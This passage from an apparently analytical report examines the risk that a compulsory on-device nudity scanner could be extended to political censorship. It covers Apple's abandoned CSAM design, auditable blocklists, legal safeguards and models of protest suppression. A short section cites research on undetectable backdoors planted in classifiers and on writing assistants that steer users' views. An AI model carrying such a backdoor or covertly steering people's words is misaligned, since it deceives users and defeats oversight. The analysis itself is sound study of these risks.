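These cases do not show how often filters spread, because people write about the filters that changed and nobody counts the spam filters and parental controls that have done the same job for twenty years. The cases are also related, since British judges, regulators and companies knew what the others had done. The cases support the modest prediction that a compulsory filter already in operation will probably be extended to other illegal material, but they are much weaker evidence that a democracy would extend it to lawful dissent. Only Russia openly used its filter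 against calls to protest, and it already had weak courts and a compliant parliament.

A small risk can still become large over time. If the chance that a scanner gains a political target is p in any one year, the chance that this happens at least once in n years is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the risk of scanning spreading beyond its first purpose is 1% a year, the risk over 20 years is 18%, and at 5% a year it is 64%. Both rates are assumptions, and the real risk would vary from year to year, rising sharply after a terrorist attack or the election of an authoritarian government.

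### Signal's "never" and the case for legal limits

Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, announced the nudity filter at London Tech Week on 8 June 2026 (Brussels Signal, *Signal accuses UK of creating a mass surveillance system*). Signal, the organisation behind the encrypted messaging app, replied the same day in *Surveillance Is Not Safety* (2026) that mass surveillance and censorship capabilities "never remain narrowly scoped". It predicted that the government would use the system to detect "nudity today and political speech tomorrow".

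Taken literally, "never" is too strong. Germany repealed its blocking law, and the IWF's list did not expand to include the other things British courts ordered providers to block. Signal appeals to history but describes no particular case, although it links to reporting on Europol's request. Its prediction is more persuasive as a warning about who controls the scope of scanning. The phone's owner would not choose what the filter detects, and a later government could change what it detects.

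Defenders of scanning can reply that any power a democracy gives its officials could be extended beyond its first purpose, and that the law can set limits, as it does for police powers of arrest. Parliament could limit a filter to nude images, forbid reports to the police, and require a new Act for any change. Levy and Robinson believe the legal and policy problems can be solved. British law already has a limit of this kind, since Ofcom's power to order scanning of private messages does not cover terrorist content.

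American wiretapping law suggests that limits on the purpose of surveillance can loosen over time. In 1968 Congress allowed investigators to tap telephones only for listed crimes and with a judge's approval. It has lengthened the list many times since, including after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but a judge must still approve each criminal wiretap. A scanner that checks everyone's messages automatically has no step at which a judge reviews the individual case.

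Legal limits also depend on who is in office. A British parliament cannot bind the next one, and by September Andy Burnham had replaced Starmer. Burnham kept the plan much as it was, but a different successor could have asked for more. In a healthy democracy, the public would hear about such a change and could vote against those who made it. That protects against a government quietly adding a few slogans to the scan, but much less against one with a large majority and a frightened electorate.

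### A feature built for one country

Signal's statement also warns that governments would use the system "both in the UK and abroad". Apple and Google supply much the same operating system to phones almost everywhere. A filter built for Britain could therefore sit unused on phones in other countries, as LINE's keyword filter did on phones outside China. Another government would then ask Apple or Google to switch on the existing filter and change what it looks for.

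An existing scanner would weaken one argument companies use to oppose court orders. In 2016 a US court ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in the San Bernardino mass shooting. Apple objected that the order would force it to create a dangerous tool that did not exist. The FBI found another way in and dropped the case. A company that already shipped a scanner could still object to a new target, but it could no longer argue that it had no scanner. Mr Justice Arnold's ruling against BT shows that a judge may count an existing system as a reason to grant an order.

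China would gain little from a British precedent, because its market is large enough to get what it wants without one. In 2005, for example, it obtained a censored version of Skype. A very small country might not get its way even if Apple had already built the scanner. The precedent would matter most for governments in between, whose markets are too small to make Apple build a scanner but large enough that Apple would rather change a setting than stop selling phones there.

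Signal and WhatsApp have threatened to leave the UK rather than weaken encryption, according to TechSpot. Withdrawing the iPhone from a country would cost Apple far more, and the British plan includes fines for companies and possible criminal liability for executives. Other governments could copy those penalties along with the filter. Russian legislators cited Germany's 2017 law on illegal social media posts when they proposed a stricter one that year.

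Some evidence also goes against the export argument. Apple's Communication Safety has been checking pictures on phones since 2021, and no government is publicly known to have demanded that it look for political images. But a demand could have been made in secret, and because parents can switch the feature off, it would be poorly suited to censorship as it stands. A compulsory British filter would be a more useful model for other governments, because Apple and Google would already have made it cover every app and stay switched on.

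## What safeguards have been proposed, and would they hold?

A compulsory filter would be less useful to other governments if nobody, including its maker, could secretly change what it looks for. Apple tried to design such a scanner in 2021 and never switched it on, but the plan is still the most detailed public attempt to confine a scanner to one purpose.

### Apple's design, step by step

The plan covered photographs that people stored in iCloud, Apple's online storage service. Apple (2021) set itself the goal that users should not have to trust Apple itself, or any group of organisations under the same government. The system would have worked like this:

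1. Child-protection organisations in at least two countries with separate governments give Apple their hashes of abuse images. Apple keeps only the hashes that come from both countries.
2. Apple scrambles each hash with a secret key and stores the results in a table. Every iPhone in the world receives the same table as part of iOS.
3. When the owner uploads a photo to iCloud, the phone computes its perceptual hash with Apple's NeuralHash software and looks it up in the table. The phone cannot tell whether it has found a match.
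4. The phone attaches an encrypted "safety voucher" to the photo, which contains the hidden result and a low-resolution copy.
5. Apple's server can open the vouchers of matching photos only when an account has about 30 of them.
6. A different hash on the server checks the low-resolution copies, to weed out pictures that somebody has altered to fool NeuralHash. An Apple employee then looks at them. If they show abuse, the employee closes the account and reports it to a body such as NCMEC.

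Anyone who turned off iCloud Photos would have avoided the scan.

### A list that the phone can use but not read

The matching relies on private set intersection, which lets two parties find the items they have in common without revealing the others. Decentralized Thoughts' *The Private Set Intersection (PSI) Protocol of the Apple CSAM Detection System* (2021) explains Apple's version, which multiplies points on an elliptic curve by a secret number. The multiplication is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the number from the result.

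Let α be Apple's secret number and g a public starting point. The software turns each picture's hash x into a point H(x). For every listed picture the table contains αH(x), and Apple also publishes αg. In a slightly simplified version, the phone checks a photo by looking up the table entry P in the place where αH(x) would be. It then picks two random numbers, β and γ, and computes:

Q = βH(x) + γg

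S = βP + γ(αg)

If the photo is on the list, P equals αH(x), so S equals α(βH(x) + γg), which is αQ. The phone locks the voucher with a key made from S and sends Q with it. Apple's server multiplies Q by α to get S and unlocks the voucher. If the photo is not on the list, S is a random point that the server cannot compute, and the voucher stays locked. The phone does not have α, so it cannot determine whether the photo is on the list.

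A second, inner layer of encryption protects the low-resolution copy. The phone splits the key to this layer into shares and puts one in each voucher. The method, called threshold secret sharing, is similar to drawing a straight line, which takes two points because any number of lines can pass through a single point. Apple's scheme uses more complicated curves, so the server needs about 30 shares to recover the key.

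The server could still have counted the vouchers it unlocked and learned that someone had, say, 12 matches. To prevent this, the phone occasionally sends a decoy voucher, which unlocks but contains a useless share. Decentralized Thoughts gives the example of an account with 95 vouchers that unlock, 25 of them real matches and 70 decoys. Apple can neither recover the key nor tell how many of the 95 are real matches.

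| Part of the design | Whom it protects | What people still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Scrambled table | Victims, because nobody can reconstruct their pictures from it | That the hidden list contains only abuse images |
| Private set intersection | Owners, because Apple learns nothing about unlisted photos | That the phone runs the software Apple describes |
| Threshold and decoys | Owners who have only a few false matches | That Apple keeps the threshold high |
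| Two-country rule | Owners, from additions by a single government | That the governments do not cooperate |
| Human review | Owners, from false matches and planted pictures | That the reviewers are free to say no |

The mathematics protects every picture that is not on the list. If a government got protest leaflets onto the list, the same mathematics would reliably identify people who had 30 of them.

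### Who could check the list?

Apple planned to publish a short fingerprint of the table with every version of iOS, so that owners could compare it with the one on their phones and confirm that everybody had the same table. Apple also offered to let auditors visit and confirm that the table contained only hashes that both countries' organisations had supplied.

Canetti and Kaptchuk (2021), in *The Broken Promise of Apple’s Announced Forbidden-photo Reporting System*, objected that neither the phone nor the public could verify any of this. Even NCMEC could not have checked mathematically that Apple had used only NCMEC's hashes. Apple had to fill the empty slots in the table with random points, and an extra hash, once scrambled, looks just like a random point. The size of the table limits the number of extras. For example, if Apple had built a table for a million hashes with 20% spare room,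 it could have hidden up to 200,000 unauthorised entries there.

In *End-to-End Secure Messaging with Traceability Only for Illegal Content*, Bartusek, Garg and colleagues later found a gap in Apple's security proof. The proof held only if the limit on the list's size was large compared with other settings, so a dishonest server could have included many more entries than an honest one. They also showed how to close the gap with little overhead.

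Apple's better protection was its human reviewers, who would have judged whether a picture showed child abuse, not whether it was really on the list. A government that secretly added a picture of a leaflet to the list would have achieved nothing unless it also told the reviewers what to look for and made them report it. Apple promised to refuse such demands. But reviewers are employees who have to obey local law, and Apple does not run its service alone everywhere. A state-owned company in Guizhou province has operated iCloud in mainland China since 2018, though Apple says that it controls the encryption keys. Apple planned to start scanning only in the United States.

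### Why Apple gave it up

Apple postponed the plan within weeks. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) had delivered a petition against it with more than 60,000 signatures. In December 2022 Apple dropped the plan for good. KSL NewsRadio's *Apple abandons controversial plan to check iOS devices and iCloud photos* quotes a statement in which Apple said that children could be protected "without companies combing through personal data" and that it would work on Communication Safety instead. Apple announced fully encrypted iCloud backups at the same time.

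Apple gave a fuller explanation the following August, when Sarah Gardner of the Heat Initiative, a child-safety group, warned the company that she was about to campaign for the original plan. Apple (2023) replied that it had looked at scanning "from virtually every angle" and found no practical way to do it without endangering users' privacy and security. It said scanning would give data thieves new weaknesses to exploit. Scanning for one kind of content could also create a desire to search other kinds, including text and encrypted messages, and a system built for one government might have to serve others. Apple asked how users could be sure that nobody had reconfigured the tool to look for "political activity or religious persecution". It also mentioned parents who had got into trouble over innocent pictures of their babies.

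Some of these arguments fit ordinary server scanning better than Apple's own design, which would have revealed nothing to the company about most people's photos. The letter also does not identify a new technical flaw. But the question about reconfiguration is central to the 2021 plan, because Apple had answered it then with audits and a promise to refuse. Two years later, Apple no longer thought that promise was enough. It also had a commercial reason to reach that conclusion, because it markets its phones as private.

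### Designs that let outsiders check more

In the same month as Apple's announcement, *Identifying Harmful Media in End-to-End Encrypted Communication* (Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2021) presented a system for matching pictures in encrypted messages against a list. Like Apple's, it could keep the list secret from users. It could also find near copies by comparing a picture with a million others, but this took about 27 seconds and missed almost 17% of slightly altered pictures. IETF's *Techniques for detecting known illegal material in end-to-end encrypted communications* notes that these protocols, unlike Apple's, reveal to the server whether each picture matches, without waiting for a threshold number of matches.

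The two Princeton researchers then warned in the Washington Post that the technology they had invented was dangerous, because a company could replace the list of abuse images with any other list without its users ever knowing.

*Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2023) later addressed that problem by proposing three checks that work without publishing the list. Outside organisations can certify that they have approved everything on the list. The company can prove that a particular lawful picture is not on it. And users eventually learn if one of their pictures has caused a false match. A newspaper could ask for proof that the list does not include the photograph of the man who stood in front of the tanks near Tiananmen Square. This check works well for famous pictures, but somebody has to think to ask about them, and nobody can ask about a leaflet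 that does not exist yet.

Canetti and Kaptchuk suggest a more general test. NCMEC could demonstrate that Apple's nudity classifier would flag every picture on the list by using a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A protest leaflet would fail this test, but legal pornography would pass, as would an abuse image altered to make the scanner recognise a dissident's face. Canetti and Kaptchuk also suggest that police, courts and companies sign each picture as they handle it, so that the public could see statistics about where the entries came from. The phone would not take part in the scan if any proof failed.

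### A blocklist with signatures

The fullest answer to secret additions comes from Google. Thomas, Meiklejohn and colleagues (2023), in *Robust, privacy-preserving, transparent, and auditable on-device blocklisting*, compared eight earlier systems, including Apple's, and found that none proved who had listed an item, that everybody had the same list, or that an auditor could reconstruct it. Their own system blocks or warns and never reports:

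- Each curator signs every entry it adds. The phone ignores an entry that lacks a valid signature, or enough of them if the rules require several.
- The company records every version of the list in a public log that it can add to but not rewrite. Phones check that their copy is in the log, and outside witnesses can confirm that everyone sees the same log.
- Only the phone learns the result. If it blocks something, the owner can take the signed proof to a journalist or a judge.
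- Selected auditors can see the original material behind the entries.

All this requires little storage or computing. An entry takes up 98 bytes, so a list of a million needs 98 megabytes. A Pixel 6 Pro spent about 0.17 milliseconds on each check and the server 0.076 milliseconds, so the server could answer some 13,000 queries a second. In a version that keeps the list off the phone, the server needed far longer, 1.4 seconds of computing per query for a list of about 870,000 entries.

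Thomas and colleagues use cryptographic hashes, which match only exact copies, to rule out false matches. Adding a space to a banned manifesto would therefore get it past the filter. This makes the system a poor tool for censorship, but also a weak defence against abuse images, which offenders can alter just as easily.

An owner who uses the right to complain about a block has to reveal that they had the item, and a stored proof could incriminate them if the police forced them to unlock the phone. Thomas and colleagues suggest that phones may have to delete the results immediately unless the owner asks to keep them. They take no position on whether anyone should use their system.

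Bartusek and colleagues propose a system that traces items on the list to their first sender instead of blocking them. Every message carries a hidden signature, and if a recipient reports a listed item, the company can identify the person who first sent it, however many people have forwarded it since. The first sender of anything else stays anonymous, even to the company. Outside bodies have to authorise the list, and every phone can verify that they did. Signing a message takes tens of milliseconds, adds about 3.5 kilobytes and makes delivery about 15% slower.

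The protection fails only if the company and all the authorising bodies conspire when they create the keys. The design also means that someone who sends a leaked document before it goes on the list will stay anonymous, but the next person to send out a fresh copy after it is listed would be identifiable.

### Can anyone prove what a model does?

These proposals all depend on a list of known items. A censor would probably want to use a classifier or a language model instead, which has no such list to certify.

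A company could still publish a fingerprint of the model and its written instructions, and phones could block any other model or instructions. The company could also prove that a given answer came from that model. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reports producing such a proof in just under 15 minutes for one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. But a phone's owner can check an answer by running the model again, so the proof would be most useful to a government that suspected people of tampering with their scanners.

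The public mainly needs to know what the model flags. This is easier to check when the scanner is on a phone, because anyone who extracts the model can test it. Suppose researchers try it on n lawful political messages and it flags none. If it flags such messages at a true rate of r, the chance of that result is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n. After 10,000 messages without a flag, they could be fairly confident that the rate was below 0.03%. Someone sending 50 similar messages a day would then lose at most about one every two months.

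The test covers only messages like the ones in the sample. It would miss a name that the model had learned to recognise, or a slogan that appeared the following week. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a classifier can build in a backdoor that no feasible amount of outside testing will find. With the right key, the trainer can change the verdict on almost any input by altering the input slightly. For certain kinds of model, even a full inspection of the parameters does not reveal the backdoor.

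A language model's instructions are easier to judge, because people can read them. They can see, for example, that "block harmful extremism" is a broader rule than "block nude images". But two models can apply the same instruction very differently, so publishing it does not show what either model would block. Canetti and Kaptchuk note that nobody can define an abuse image as an algorithm, so no proof can establish that a list is correct. Sedition is even harder to define. Cryptography can establish that everybody has the same list or model, and who approved it, but people have to judge whether the approval was right.

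### Legal limits

Lawyers and campaigners therefore look for rules that would bind the people who make these decisions. A law could require a judge to approve the target list, or every change to it. Balsa and Shvartzshnaider note that a wiretap warrant requires evidence about a suspect. Approval of a list would be a weaker safeguard, because the judge would be allowing a search of everybody's phone without evidence about anyone.

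The alternative is to scan only the devices of named people. Abelson and colleagues mention installing scanners covertly on suspects' devices, or by court order on those of former offenders. This is much easier to reconcile with privacy law. But child-protection groups are attracted to scanning mainly because it could find offenders nobody suspects yet, and targeted scanning can't do that.

A ban on using scanning for other purposes would be stronger if courts rejected evidence obtained in breach of it and officials who broke it faced punishment. An expiry date forces politicians to decide again, and renewal isn't guaranteed. The EU's interim rules lapsed for months in 2026 because the European Parliament and member governments disagreed.

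Independent audits can work for lists of pictures. In 2024 NCMEC published the results of an outside company's audit of its hash list. The audit confirmed that 99.99% of the files were abuse material. Auditors would also need access to the matching software, because it can have a hidden second purpose.

People can appeal only if they know that something was blocked. The law could forbid silent blocking and require the phone to give a reason and name the curator responsible. Most people still would not appeal. *Outside Looking In*, a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) (Kamara, Knodel and colleagues, 2021), cites figures from Facebook for half of 2019. Users appealed against fewer than 1% of 4.8 billion removals, and Facebook restored 10.1 million items as a result, so more than a fifth of the appeals must have succeeded. Even a successful appeal may come too late, for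 example when the blocked message was about a demonstration that same night.

A ban on reports would protect privacy, and an off switch would also protect against censorship. Thomas and colleagues go further and would let users choose on their phones which curators to trust, so that someone could accept a child-protection charity's entries and ignore the interior ministry's. A right to install other software would also let people avoid a scanner. EU law has required Apple to allow other app stores on iPhones since 2024, but Apple still checks every app before it can run, and owners cannot replace iOS.

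### Can the risks be managed?

Levy and Robinson believe good engineering can deal with the main objections. Besides their common, audited list, they point to the several independent checks that companies already run on a report before it reaches the police. These checks would apply even if an attacker made an innocent picture match the list.

With the proposed grooming warning, the company sees a conversation only if the child chooses to report it. Such a tool needs no secret list of pictures, and it gives the police only what a participant chooses to hand over.

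Levy and Robinson acknowledge that a poor design could be catastrophic, and they left evaluating real designs to others, in particular REPHRAIN, a British research centre for online harms. When REPHRAIN examined several government-funded prototypes in 2023, its director, Awais Rashid, said the prototypes had no built-in safeguards against being used to monitor other communications. The engineers who tried first had not produced a safe design, though this does not prove that one is impossible.

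Several organisations think the only reliable safeguard is not to install the scanner. EFF called Apple's plan "a backdoor to increased surveillance and censorship around the world". The Internet Architecture Board also opposes compulsory scanning. EDRi, a network of European digital-rights groups, wants searches limited to individual suspects and approved by a judge, and rejects any method that gets around end-to-end encryption. Abelson and colleagues want countries that forbid bulk interception to forbid population-wide on-device scanning too.

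In the CDT report, Kamara and colleagues conclude that two other ways of finding harmful content, user reports and analysis of metadata (such as how many strangers an account contacts), leave the guarantees of encryption intact. Companies can verify user reports with a technique called message franking. The sender's app attaches a cryptographic seal to each message, and the company stamps the seal without being able to read the text. If the recipient reports the message, the company can check that the text matches the seal, so nobody can invent an incriminating message.

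User reports work when somebody in the conversation objects to it. They reveal grooming and harassment, but not two offenders who willingly exchange pictures. Levy and Robinson also doubt that metadata can fill the gap, because the police cannot justify an arrest with an unexplained AI flag. A company can close a spammer's account on that basis, but prosecutors need the content of the messages. Opponents of scanning therefore have to accept that some abuse will go undetected.

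User reports also carry a political risk. An informer in a protest group could report its members, and franking would prove that they wrote the reported messages. But the state would need an informer in every group, whereas a scanner would already be on every phone.

### If the government controls the courts and the company

Most of these safeguards depend on someone who can refuse the government. A government that appoints the judges and can give orders to the phone maker can get around nearly all of them.

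| Safeguard | What such a government could do |
|---|---|
| Approval by a judge | Bring the list to a loyal judge |
| Ban on other uses | Amend it, or call protest "terrorism" |
| Expiry date | Renew the law |
| Hashes from two countries | Find an ally with the same enemies |
| Independent audit | License only auditors it trusts |
| The same list for everyone | Order a separate national version |
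| Notice and appeal | Order silent blocking, or reject the appeals |
| No reports | Order an update that sends them |
| Off switch and other software | Remove the switch and block modified phones |

Apple's two-country rule would be hard for a government to get around alone, but many have allies that could help. China, Russia and several Central Asian states belong to the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, which treats separatism as a common threat alongside terrorism. Two of its members could easily agree on a list of Uyghur songs to scan for.

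A government can sometimes change a phone's software without the company's consent. Abelson and colleagues describe how French and Dutch police took over EncroChat, an encrypted phone network, by subverting its update server. A public log of software versions, with witnesses in other countries, would make this harder to do secretly, because phones that checked the log would refuse any update missing from it.

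People could therefore still learn something from the signatures and logs. If a ministry signed an order to block a strike leaflet, a worker could send the proof to a newspaper abroad. Thomas and colleagues admit that their system assumes such complaints lead to a correction. Where complaints don't, they write, the system would bring "significant, albeit known, risks for censorship". Public knowledge of those risks may not deter a government that passes its censorship laws openly.

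Foreign companies can resist government pressure longer than domestic ones, since their engineers and most of their customers live elsewhere. They can also argue that, with a single worldwide list, a leaflet banned by one government would disappear from phones everywhere. But companies can make an exception for a country that matters enough to them, as Apple did when it first limited AirDrop only in China.

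Refusing to build a scanner is not a complete defence against such a government either, because it can order a company to write one, as North Korea has in effect done. But refusal does cause a delay, since engineers have to write the software, test it and install it on phones, and somebody may notice and expose it before it works. If a scanner were already in place, the same government could skip most of those steps in the week before a general strike.

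## Could on-device scanning stop dissent before it starts?

A scanner already on people's phones could hold back a general strike in four ways. It could block messages about the strike, so that fewer people heard of it. It could frighten people who knew about the scanner into keeping quiet. It could report the organisers early enough for the police to detain them. And it could change what people write, through the keyboard or a writing assistant. No study has measured what an AI scanner on phones does to protest, so any estimate must rely on theory and on research into older kinds of censorship and surveillance.

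### Why the first few people matter

Governments that look secure sometimes fall within months. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Kuran (1989) recounts that the CIA considered the Shah of Iran's position very secure in September 1977, 16 months before he fled. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. Early in 1917, Lenin told a Swiss audience that older men like himself would not live to see Russia's revolution, and the Tsar fell within weeks.

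Kuran argues that people who dislike their government hide it while the opposition looks weak, which he calls preference falsification. In his model, people deciding which side to support in public consider both the reward or punishment they can expect and the discomfort of saying something they do not believe. The expected reward or punishment depends on how many others seem to be on each side. When the opposition appears to grow, speaking out becomes safer, and everyone who does so makes it safer for the next person. A minor event can therefore set off a collapse that nobody expected.

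A scanner could interfere with this process without changing anyone's opinion of the government. It would only have to keep the opposition looking small.

The sociologist Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, shows how much can depend on one person. Someone's threshold is the number of others who have to join a protest before they will. Suppose 100 people in a square have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts shouting, which brings in the person with threshold 1, and those two bring in the person with threshold 2, until all 100 have joined.

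Removing the person with threshold 1 stops the protest at one person. The first person still shouts, but everyone else is waiting for at least two others to protest. The two crowds are almost identical, yet a newspaper would probably report a mass protest in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second.

### How much would a scanner have to block?

Blocking a single message can break the chain without removing anybody. Suppose the same 100 people share a group chat instead of a square, and each writes "I'm going" once enough others have done so. If the scanner blocks the tenth of these messages, ten people have decided to go but the others see only nine messages. The person with threshold 10 therefore stays at home, and so does everyone with a higher threshold.

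If the scanner blocks each message with probability b, all 100 people join only if the first 99 messages get through:

P(all join) = (1 − b)⁹⁹

Blocking 1% of the messages cuts the chance of a full turnout to 37%. Blocking 10% cuts it to about 1 in 34,000, and on average only ten people decide to go.

A slightly bolder crowd is much harder to stop. Suppose there are two people at each threshold from 0 to 49, so that every message that gets through prompts two more people to join. The table shows the chance that all 100 join.

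| Share of messages blocked | One person at each threshold from 0 to 99 | Two people at each threshold from 0 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 0.003% | 99% |
| 30% | Practically zero | 82% |
| 50% | Practically zero | 16% |

A scanner that missed nine messages in ten would almost certainly ruin the first protest and barely affect the second. Granovetter found the same sensitivity in a more realistic crowd, where thresholds cluster around an average of 25. When their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they vary, passes about 12.2, the number of rioters jumps from about six to nearly 100. Nobody knows the thresholds of a real population, so the model can't predict how good a scanner has to be.

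Most protests in such a model fail without any censorship. Granovetter imagined a city with equal numbers of people at every threshold from 0 to 99, where crowds of 100 form at random. In 51% of these crowds, at most one person acts, because the crowd happens to lack someone with a threshold of 0 or 1. A government that installed a scanner and then saw no protest could easily credit the scanner for a result that was due to chance.

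Friends can influence people more than strangers do. Granovetter describes someone in a crowd of 100 who will join once half the crowd has. Only 48 have joined, but they include 15 of this person's 20 friends. If each friend counts double, the share feels like 52.5%, and the person joins. Private messages mostly pass between people who know each other, so blocking them could hide the examples that persuade people most.

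Real people are also less predictable than the model assumes. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) simulates people who sometimes act too early or hold back too long, with an average error rate of 3%. At Granovetter's critical point, only a quarter of the groups of 100 reached nearly full participation when everybody followed their threshold exactly. With the errors, participation reached 100% within 25 rounds. Groups of 1,000 needed only ten rounds, while groups of ten remained unpredictable.

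In a large population, somebody will eventually act before it seems safe. Deleting a few early messages might stop a plan among friends, but stopping citywide dissent would require the scanner to keep blocking messages for as long as people were angry. Software can do that more easily than human censors. However, the people in Macy and Evtushenko's simulation could always see how many others had joined, and a scanner would hide some of that information.

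### What censors choose to stop

Chinese censors seem to have understood the importance of crowds. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), King, Pan and Roberts collected 3.67 million posts on 85 topics from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011. Their software downloaded posts before the censors reached them, then kept checking which had disappeared. The researchers analysed a random sample of 127,283 posts. On average, censors removed about 13% of posts.

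The team identified 87 sudden surges in discussion and the event behind each one. When the event could bring people together outside the government's control, censors removed a share of posts that was on average 27 percentage points higher during the surge than at other times. For government policies and other news, the share was slightly lower than usual. For three events of the first kind, including the arrest of the artist Ai Weiwei and protests in Inner Mongolia, censors removed about 80% of posts, whether the writer attacked the government or defended it. They left up a post calling one city's government "shameless with greed".

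Censors also removed posts that were not political. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, a rumour that iodised salt protected people from radiation caused a rush to buy salt in Zhejiang province, and censors removed many of the posts about it.

This study is good evidence of what the censors were trying to stop, but it did not measure whether any protest failed as a result. It also missed posts that websites blocked before publication and things people never dared to write. The data are from 2011, before Xi Jinping became leader. Law describes WeChat blocking the joke about immortality, which was very unlikely to bring a crowd together, so censorship may have become broader since then, or private chats may follow different rules.

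If a government did want to stop crowds above all, a language model would suit it well. In 2011, censors removing posts about riots in the town of Zengcheng had to read the search results to separate those posts from ones about the town's lychee harvest. King and colleagues wrote that no automated method could match the censors' accuracy, but a current language model can tell the two kinds of post apart. The censors also took up to a day to remove most posts, whereas a model on the phone would block a message before it was sent.

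### Finding the organisers

As the earlier arithmetic showed, a scanner too inaccurate for blocking could still identify most of a strike's organisers if its errors were independent. The police would then detain the people with the lowest thresholds in Granovetter's model, meaning those willing to act when few others have, and people who wait for others to act first would have nobody to follow.

The best evidence comes from China. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, argues that dictators lack the information to tell their determined opponents from people who are merely dissatisfied, so they have to keep the dissatisfied quiet with benefits for everybody, such as welfare. Better surveillance lets them arrest the determined opponents and spend less on the rest.

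Xu tested this with the Golden Shield Project, a police programme of population databases, identity tracking and internet surveillance that counties completed at different times. He compared how counties changed after completing it with how others changed over the same period. Surveillance led local governments to spend more on public security, hold more political prisoners, and provide less welfare and other public goods. Unmeasured differences between the counties could still explain part of this, though the results held up under several other methods. Xu's evidence is about what governments did, so it doesn't show how many protests they prevented.

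In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied how protest in China relates to local governments' purchases of facial-recognition AI. Governments bought more of it after unrest, and places that had bought it then had less unrest, even in weather that usually brings people onto the streets.

*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, tries to separate the effect of fear of being seen from the effect of early arrest on protests. It uses 8.2 million street-view images to map cameras across China and compares the map with 136,330 protests. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. Cameras without facial recognition made no reliable difference to a city's total. The most heavily watched places had fewer protests within 200 metres, with signs that some had moved a few streets away. The paper concludes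 that the larger effect comes from identifying organisers before a protest grows. Cities that buy facial recognition may also have more police, so the comparison cannot prove this.

Facial recognition can identify people only where there is a camera. A scanner on a phone could find someone who had so far only written to three friends about a protest, which would give the police more time to act. Reports from phones could therefore plausibly prevent more protests than cameras do, but nobody has tested this.

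Early arrests may also cause less anger than late ones. Xu cites a study of police repression in Guatemala, in which the authorities could destroy opposition groups by acting against their secret preparations, but repressing open protests provoked more dissent. A scanner would be most useful while groups are still preparing in secret.

### Does knowing about a scanner keep people quiet?

The second way a scanner could stop dissent is deterrence, which works only if people know about the scanner. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, counted visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Visits fell abruptly, by between a fifth and a third depending on the calculation, which suggests that people avoided lawful reading because they feared being watched.

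A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as changes in the news about terrorism. Marthews and Tucker (2017), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, also found that Google searches for sensitive terms fell after the revelations, but by only a few per cent. Preibusch (2015), in *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden*, found that most people's habits hardly changed. All three studies concern what people read or how they protect their privacy, and organising a strike takes more courage than reading a Wikipedia article about bombs.

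Fear of scanning may also wear off. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, argue that surveillance in China makes people follow everyday rules more closely, partly because they watch themselves and one another. The effect weakens as people get used to being watched and reassess the risk. A government could restore the fear by publicly punishing a few people for what their phones had reported, but it would need to keep finding people to punish.

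Software may also damage trust between people less than informers do. Xu (2023), in *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences*, gave college students in two regions of China different information about how the state watches people. Digital surveillance was less likely than surveillance by people to undermine the students' trust in one another. This is an advantage for a government that wants obedience without resentment. But friends who still trust each other can organise in person, which a network of informers would make harder.

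A secret scanner gives people no reason to censor themselves, but if the government announces it, those with most to hide will look for a way around it. Guo and Kostka observe in *Knowing Is Disturbing* that authoritarian governments largely conceal digital censorship and surveillance, and that propaganda makes these practices seem normal. A publicly known child-safety filter whose political targets people only suspected would fit this pattern.

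Surveillance can also encourage dissent. Nandong's *State surveillance and collective dissent* presents a theoretical model in which citizens expect a well-informed government to repress more, which creates fear. But surveillance also reveals something about how good or bad present conditions are, so when citizens have access to public information, surveillance can help them coordinate and give them more reason to dissent.

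### Changing the words

The North Korean phone that replaced the word for South Korea with "puppet state" was an obvious example of the fourth method. A subtler keyboard could leave "strike" out of its suggestions, or keep correcting it to "strict". A writing assistant could decline to draft a leaflet, or turn "We demand his resignation" into "We hope for improvements".

There is some evidence that assistants can influence what people say. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that favoured one answer, and it affected both the opinions in their texts and those they gave in a survey afterwards.

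Social media is a much safer subject than the fall of a government. People with strong views can also ignore a suggestion or type the word again, so steering would be a poor way to stop organisers. It might have more effect on the people they need to reach. If a friend's message about the strike sounds half-hearted, someone who would have joined had the friend sounded confident may stay at home. This is a guess based on the threshold model, and no experiment has tested it on protest.

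### What happens when both sides have the technology?

Phones help protesters too, so the question is whether scanning them would help the government more than the phones help its opponents. *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (Dragu and Lupu, 2020) addresses the general form of this question. It defines preventive repression as what governments do to reduce the risk that opposition groups will threaten their power. This includes monitoring, censorship and other ways of stopping people from organising.

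In their model, the government chooses how much effort r to put into preventive repression, and the opposition chooses how much effort p to put into organising. S(r) is the chance that the government stops the opposition before it can organise. G(p) is the chance that an opposition that does get organised brings the government down. So:

P(government falls) = (1 − S(r)) × G(p)

Better technology makes it easier for a government to repress and for its opposition to organise. Dragu and Lupu prove that the government always represses more as a result, both because repression is easier and because it expects a better-equipped opposition to try harder. The opposition may organise more or less, because organising is easier but also more likely to fail.

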